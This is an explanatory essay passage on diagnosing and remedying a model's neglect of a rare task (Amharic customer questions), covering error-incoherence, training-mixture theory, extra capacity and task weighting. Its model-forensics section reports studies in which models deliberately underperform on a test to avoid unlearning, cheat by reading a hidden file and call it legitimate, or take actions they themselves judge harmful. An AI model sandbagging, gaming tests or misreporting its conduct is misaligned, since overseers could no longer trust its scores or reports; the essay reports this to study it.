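Researchers can search for B's features directly if they know what to look for. Huang and colleagues located each task's features in models that had clearly learned the task, then measured how strongly the same kind of feature appeared in the other models. The company could do the same, starting with a larger model that answers Amharic questions well.

Some signal will appear by chance. In the artificial setting, with d input numbers and N neurons, a model with randomly chosen features captures N/d of any task's signal on average. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust the captured share, s:

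adjusted signal = (s − N/d) / (1 − N/d)

With nine neurons and 100 inputs, a model that captured 9% of B's signal would have an adjusted signal of zero. Without the adjustment, the model might appear to have partly learned B.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Narrow models forget a rare task between batches of its examples, so a copy saved just after such a batch could contain features that the finished model lacks.

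A feature can also be present without affecting the answers. A model may distinguish Amharic questions about refunds from those about repairs only because this helps it predict the next word. Altering the feature and checking whether the answer changes, as in the number comparison task, gives stronger evidence. Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence, because the model may store the skill in a form that the search doesn't cover.

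### Do the wrong answers serve a goal?

Guesses and consistent mistakes can produce the same score. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate them by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. The fraction of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*:

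error-incoherence = variance / error

The share of a model's error that is due to variance ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all of its error comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues associate failures mostly due to bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures mostly due to variance with industrial accidents.

Several earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were tested on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones.

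Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. In an artificial task where models imitated a step-by-step optimization procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal.

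The split is less useful for classifying neglect. Suppose each Amharic question has twenty possible answers. We can write the model's answer as twenty numbers, with a 1 for the option it picks and a 0 for each of the others. One of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues used is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and those for the right answer. The error is 2 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one.

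| Behaviour on B | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Always gives A's answer, which is right for 5% of B questions | 5% | 1.90 | 0 | 0% |
| Always gives each option a 5% probability | 5% if it has to pick | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |

Low error-incoherence on B rules out guessing afresh each time, but it does not establish a wrong goal. The model without the capacity to store one branch's 14-day return period always gives A's answer, because it has learned only the 30-day rule. Even a model that always reports complete uncertainty has an error-incoherence of zero, since its answer never changes.

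Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second. Neglect of B could belong to either, depending on whether the 99:1 weighting counts as part of the objective.

Supplying the missing information is a more direct test. If the company writes the 14-day rule into the prompt, a model that only lacked the fact should start using it. If the model can repeat the rule correctly but still tells customers 30 days, missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the error. The model might be pursuing another goal, or it might be bad at using information from a prompt.

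A model that answers every question and scores well below chance is probably not guessing. On questions with four options, for example, guessing gives 25%, well above a score of 5%. A model with that score may know the right answers and avoid them, or a rule learned from A may be leading it to the wrong ones. Barzdukas and colleagues tested a rule of the first kind in one version of their experiment. They replaced the refusals with a rule that picks the option after the right one, which a model can follow perfectly only if it knows the right answer. With twenty options, guessing gives 5%, so the company's score isn't evidence against guessing.

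### Investigating a model's motives

*Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model took a particular action, including whether it acted by mistake or knowingly. In the paper *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the prompt or the situation. Because nobody can observe the true motive, investigators look for independent experiments that support the same conclusion.

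Aditya and Gerson describe one such investigation in an Alignment Forum post. A model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, its developers will make it unlearn what it knows instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves.

The investigators checked that R1 could do the arithmetic by reversing the rule, so that a low score had the bad consequence. It then underperformed in only 5 of 432 runs. But R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well or badly. The investigators therefore made two changes to clarify that the user did not want it to fail:

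- They removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, labelled the section on consequences as meant for developers only, and made the document wordier.
- They moved the consequences to a list of deleted text, which made clear that the consequences still applied but that the user had not meant the model to see them.

A model trying to avoid unlearning would still have had a reason to fail, but with the changes combined, deliberate underperformance fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. Aditya and Gerson conclude that confusion about the user's wishes explains nearly all of the behaviour, though they are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought. The wordier document might also have made the rule less noticeable, so the second change is useful because it tests the same hypothesis in a different way.

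This investigation started from evidence that the model could do the task. The company's model has never scored above chance on B, so investigators would have to check whether it has the skill before asking why it didn't use it. They could tell the model plainly that the user wants correct answers in Amharic and see whether the score rises. If it stays at 5% however they word the request, they have no evidence that the model is choosing not to use a skill it has.

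Researchers could also show the model one right and one wrong answer of its own to each Amharic question and ask which is right. If it lacks the skill, it should pick the right one about half the time. Picking it 90% of the time would show that the model had relevant information, although recognizing an answer is often easier than producing it.

The way investigators ask can change the result. In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, a model had to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The program that gave the hints also revealed which file contained the number. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs. It called this legitimate about 80% of the time when the investigators asked afterwards about its own action, but never when they asked in the third person.

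A model's stated judgements may also be poor predictors of what it will do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Kimi K3, from the same Chinese developer, never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 programming episodes. It openly explained the problem in 70 of those 83. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in two of the dilemmas but cheated in all 120 episodes and never explained the problem.

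*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute. In simulations of the incident, six of the seven models tested frequently took an action that those same models described as harmful when asked about it directly. So even if the company's model agrees that wrong answers to Amharic speakers are unacceptable, it may not have registered the problem while answering.

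An investigation may also fail to find a single cause. Anthropic could not identify one in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, even with access to its models and their training. Tests that change one thing at a time can miss causes that act together. Aditya and Gerson studied why Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a company's surveillance work in Myanmar. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After they removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

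Neglect of B could also have more than one cause acting together. If the company's model has too little capacity and its Amharic documents are full of mistakes, either enlarging the model or correcting the documents on its own might leave the score near 5%. The developers could wrongly rule out both causes unless they also tried the two changes together.

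## Does the label change the remedy?

Each label suggests a different fix for the neglect of task B. Several of these fixes would give B a larger share of training, but they differ in how large that share should be.

| Label | Fix it suggests | Effect if B stays at 1% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Match training shares to expected use | None, because they already match |
| Capability failure | Use a larger model or better data | The model learns B once it is large enough or the data are dense enough |
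| Wrong goal | Train on cases where the two goals require different answers | Little, if the model only guesses on B |
| Outer misalignment | Weight each task by how much it matters | The model learns B if the designers give it enough weight |

### Matching training to expected use

If the company expects half of its questions to be in Amharic, matching gives B half of the training data, and a model of the same size will probably learn much more of it. But if B will stay at 1% of questions, matching keeps the training mixture that led to the neglect.

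Matching also relies on a forecast of use, which the model can influence. Amharic-speaking customers who keep getting wrong answers may stop asking. B's share of use would then fall, and a company that matched its next training run to recent use would train even less on B.

### When a mismatch works better

Even a company that cares only about its aggregate error may do better by training on a larger share of B than it expects in use. Medvedev and colleagues illustrate this with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. A student has 100 hours to study, and the error rate on each topic is 1 divided by the hours spent on it.

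| Hours on European and Chinese history | European error | Chinese error | Exam error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 1.11% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.33% | 4% | 1.6% |

If the student divides study hours in the same proportion as the exam, an extra hour of Chinese history lowers the exam error about nine times as much as an extra hour of European history. The student should move hours to Chinese history until an extra hour of either subject helps equally, which happens at 75 hours of European history and 25 of Chinese.

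If the error on each task falls in proportion to 1/n^α, where n is the number of examples, and the tasks are otherwise equally hard, the best training share for a task with test share p is proportional to

p^(1/(α+1))

For the company's 99:1 split, this gives B about 9.1% of the training data if α is 1. If α is 0.28, which means much slower learning, B gets about 2.7%.

The main theorem covers any three or more tasks that neither help nor hurt each other. If the error on at least one task depends on how many examples it gets, then for almost every test mixture, some different training mixture has a lower expected error. Exceptions include mixtures with equal shares of equally hard tasks. The improvement can be small. If α is 1/2 in the exam, the best split lowers the error only from 12.65% to 12.29%.

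The theory also assumes that the designers can get as much data as they want for each task and that the order of examples doesn't matter. They need at least a rough idea of the test shares to use it. The theory assumes that tasks don't affect each other, but the best mixture stays the same if the tasks also benefit equally from the total amount of training.

Medvedev and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with about 50 million parameters. The model had to learn 100,000 invented skills, each a rule for turning one digit into another, and apply between 10 and 50 of them in a row. Some skills were much more common than others. When 30% of the training data was single-skill examples in which all skills were equally common, the model reached 6.5% error on ten-skill problems after 1.7 billion tokens. With training data that matched the test, it needed 4.1 billion tokens to reach the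 same error. The single-skill examples were also simpler than the test problems, so the change in frequencies may not explain the whole gain.

These results concern a shortage of examples, not of capacity. In the nine-neuron model, B's features take neurons away from A, so the tasks do affect each other. If training always finds the best model of its size for the training mixture, no mixture gives a lower aggregate test error than the test mixture itself. Raising B's share of training improves B but raises the average loss if B stays at 1% of use. A company whose model has too little capacity therefore needs a reason other than average loss to train more on B, such as caring about B more than its share of use would suggest.

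In both cases, the remedy for neglect can be a distribution shift. If 1% of the company's questions are in Amharic and it trains on 9.1% Amharic, it deliberately makes the training and test distributions differ. The two were identical when the model failed, so a team that treated every mismatch as a fault would undo the remedy.

Matching the training distribution to the test distribution can also make learning computationally harder. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) studies rules that turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. It proves that an efficient learner can sometimes learn a class of these rules from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution, even with the best learning method for each.

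### A larger model

If the failure is called a lack of capability, one remedy is a larger model, which could learn B without taking anything from A. But a larger model would cost more to train and run, and Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient. Doubling B's share when it is small helps B about as much as making the model 1.8 times as large, based on the rate Gu and colleagues measured for learning thresholds.

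Multilingual models have a similar problem, which researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*. A model of fixed size can get worse at each language as it learns more of them. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found that more data did not fix this in models that convert informal spellings to standard ones. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when the total data grew with each language, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed. The study uses "capacity" to cover a shortage of parameters, less training per language and interference between languages, and its experiments do not separate them.

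Other studies found that adding languages hurt performance less. *ATLAS* (2025) describes the effect of limited capacity as mild, partly because learning one language can help with another. It found that enlarging the model did more than adding data to preserve performance as languages were added. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which added languages after a model's initial training, performance clearly declined only in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and only on one of two tasks.

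Developers can also add capacity specifically for rare material. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into nested clusters and gave each cluster its own block of parameters. The model loads only the blocks that match the current text, so documents on unrelated topics are less likely to overwrite what those blocks store. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the right atomic number for 17% of the chemical elements that appeared least often in its training data. With about 10% more parameters loaded from these blocks, accuracy rose to 83%. Although the model loads only some blocks at once, the full set can be very large, and for a model with 160 million parameters it contained 4.6 billion.

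### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

Better data may help without a larger model. Gu and colleagues tested two ways of making each rare fact more frequent without raising the rare data's total share. They compared the first with raising the share, using models with 410 million parameters and biographies of 1.28 million invented people. The last column shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy on five general tasks, compared with a model trained only on web text.

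| Biographies' share of training | Biographies kept | Facts recalled, out of the full set | Change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 0.39% | −0.58 |
| 20% | All | 0.42% | −0.58 |
| 30% | All | 0.45% | −2.09 |
| 20% | 25% | 23.53% | −0.90 |
| 20% | 50% | 37.46% | −1.02 |
| 20% | 56.25% | 39.81% | −1.10 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 1.22% | −1.34 |

Raising the biographies' share of training to 30% lowered scores on general tasks by about two points and taught the model almost nothing about the biographies, with recall still close to the 0.44% expected from random guessing. Gu and colleagues consider a loss of more than two points unacceptable. At a 40% share, recall jumped to about 80%, but a share that large leaves even less training for everything else.

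Discarding biographies at random worked much better. The remaining ones appeared more often, which took them past the learning threshold. A model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned more than 90% of their facts. Keeping more biographies increased total recall until the share kept reached somewhere between 56.25% and 62.5%, when each became too rare to learn.

The obvious drawback is that the model learns nothing about the people left out. The models that learned the most also did slightly worse on general tasks than the model trained on all the biographies at the same 20% share. Storing more facts may not explain this, because the model trained on 62.5% of the biographies learned almost none of them and did even worse on those tasks.

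The second remedy keeps every biography and adds short restatements. Gu and colleagues added lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation for about 275,000 real people from Wikipedia, while keeping the biographies' total share at 10%. The short lines use fewer tokens per fact, so the facts appear more often in the same amount of text. When the added lines were 10% as long as the original biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts as without them, and at 30% it learned about twenty times as many. In both cases, accuracy on general tasks fell about 1.8 points below the starting model's, compared with 1.6 points without the short lines.

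The company could similarly add one-line statements of opening hours and return periods in Amharic. Someone would still have to choose which facts to restate, and such short lines would teach little grammar.

### Reserving capacity for rare classes

Another approach is to set aside part of a model for rare material before common material can use it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, did this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They represent each table of parameters, W, as a sum:

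W = W_general + W_reserved

The reserved part has a simpler structure that limits how much it can store. An extra term in the training loss encourages the general part to work on its own for common classes and the reserved part to change the output for rare ones. After training, the two parts are added together, so the finished model is no larger than an ordinary one.

The researchers altered CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, so that the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. They measured the quality of generated images with FID, which compares their features with those of real images and gives better images lower scores.

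| Classes | Ordinary model | With reserved capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Most common third | 14.07 | 11.71 |
| Middle third | 15.66 | 13.04 |
| Rarest third | 22.19 | 18.73 |
| All | 10.16 | 7.52 |

Both the rare and the common classes improved, whereas showing the rare classes more often during training worsened the overall score to 11.43. When Hong and colleagues removed the reserved part from their trained model, the score for the rarest third worsened to 29.36, while the score for the most common third barely changed. The reserved part had therefore stored much of what the model had learned about rare classes.

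It is less certain that a shortage of capacity caused the original problem. Hong and colleagues' evidence is that deleting the smallest 10% of the model's parameters increased the loss proportionally more on rare classes. But the ordinary model's training loss was similar on common and rare classes, and the rarest class had only about five training images. A model that has memorized five images can have a low training loss and still generate poor new ones.

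The results show that improving B doesn't always make A worse. An ordinary training run may use capacity inefficiently, and a better method can then help both tasks. The nine-neuron model doesn't have this inefficiency, because it already uses its neurons in the best way for its training mixture.

### Separating two goals

If a model seems to pursue the wrong goal, more data on the rare task may not help unless it includes cases where that goal leads to a wrong answer. In the earlier example of return periods, the small branch has a 14-day limit. Adding questions about its opening hours would increase the branch's share of the training data without penalizing the model for saying "30 days". The company needs questions about returns at that branch. Minimax regret training searches for such cases automatically.

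Learning the exception should do little harm to the model's performance on other tasks if it has spare capacity, but otherwise the exception has to displace something else the model has learned. If the model is only guessing in Amharic, it has no competing goal on B that the extra questions could rule out, so the company must again choose between more capacity, better data and a larger share for B.

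### Who bears the cost

Calling the failure outer misalignment suggests weighting tasks by how much they matter, so someone has to choose the weights. Developers often use a formula instead. Qu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying Multi-task Online Server with Large Language Model*, describe *temperature-scaled sampling*, which makes each task's training share proportional to

p^(1/τ)

Here p is the task's original share and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a very high one makes them nearly equal. The table shows how common settings would affect the nine-neuron model. The last column assumes that B stays at 1% of use.

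| Temperature | B's training share | Features kept (A, B) | A's signal captured | B's signal captured | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9, 0 | 93.6% | 0% | 0.121 |
| 1.43 | 3.9% | 8, 1 | 92.9% | 60.8% | 0.123 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 7, 2 | 91.9% | 76.0% | 0.136 |
| 3.33 | 20.1% | 6, 3 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 0.155 |
| Very high | 50% | 5, 4 | 89.0% | 86.5% | 0.182 |

Each point B gains lowers A's signal, and by more with each exchange. As before, the first exchange is worthwhile if the designers give B more than about 1.2% of the total weight. The last lowers A's signal by 1.7 percentage points and raises B's by 3.8, so it is worthwhile only if they give B more than about 31%.

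A temperature of 2 gives B the same share as the rule from the history exam with α = 1. The exam rule lowers the aggregate error when examples are scarce. In the nine-neuron model, however, the same share raises the average loss in use, so we can justify it only by judging that B deserves more weight.

The customers harmed most are those with unusual English questions. There may be as few of them as there are Amharic speakers, and an average score may reflect their experience just as poorly.

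There is some evidence of this tradeoff in larger models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on a fixed 100 billion tokens and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural shares, so that each rare language received little training, performance remained stable. When temperature sampling gave rare languages more weight, the loss rose by up to about 0.1.

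Choosing what to measure also involves a value judgement. Qu and colleagues, most of whom worked at the travel company Trip.com, wanted one model to replace many specialized ones, so they counted how many tasks reached at least 99% of the accuracy of a model trained only on that task. On six Chinese-language tasks, one version of their method met this standard on five tasks and averaged 71.53% accuracy. Another met it on only four but averaged 71.76%, so which version is better depends on the measure used.

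Counting the tasks on which a shared model meets the standard suits a company that can keep using specialized models for the rest. If the company doesn't have that option, the count could encourage neglect, because a task at 98% of the standard and a task at 5% both count as failures. A team trying to raise the count would work on the first and might abandon the second.

The company could preserve accuracy on A by paying for a larger model or a separate one for Amharic. It would then have to decide how much money B is worth, instead of how much accuracy on A. Experiments can measure how much money or accuracy would be lost under each option and who would be affected, but they can't determine which loss is acceptable. Keeping the 99:1 mixture is also a decision about which loss to accept, even if the company chose those shares only because they matched the text it had.
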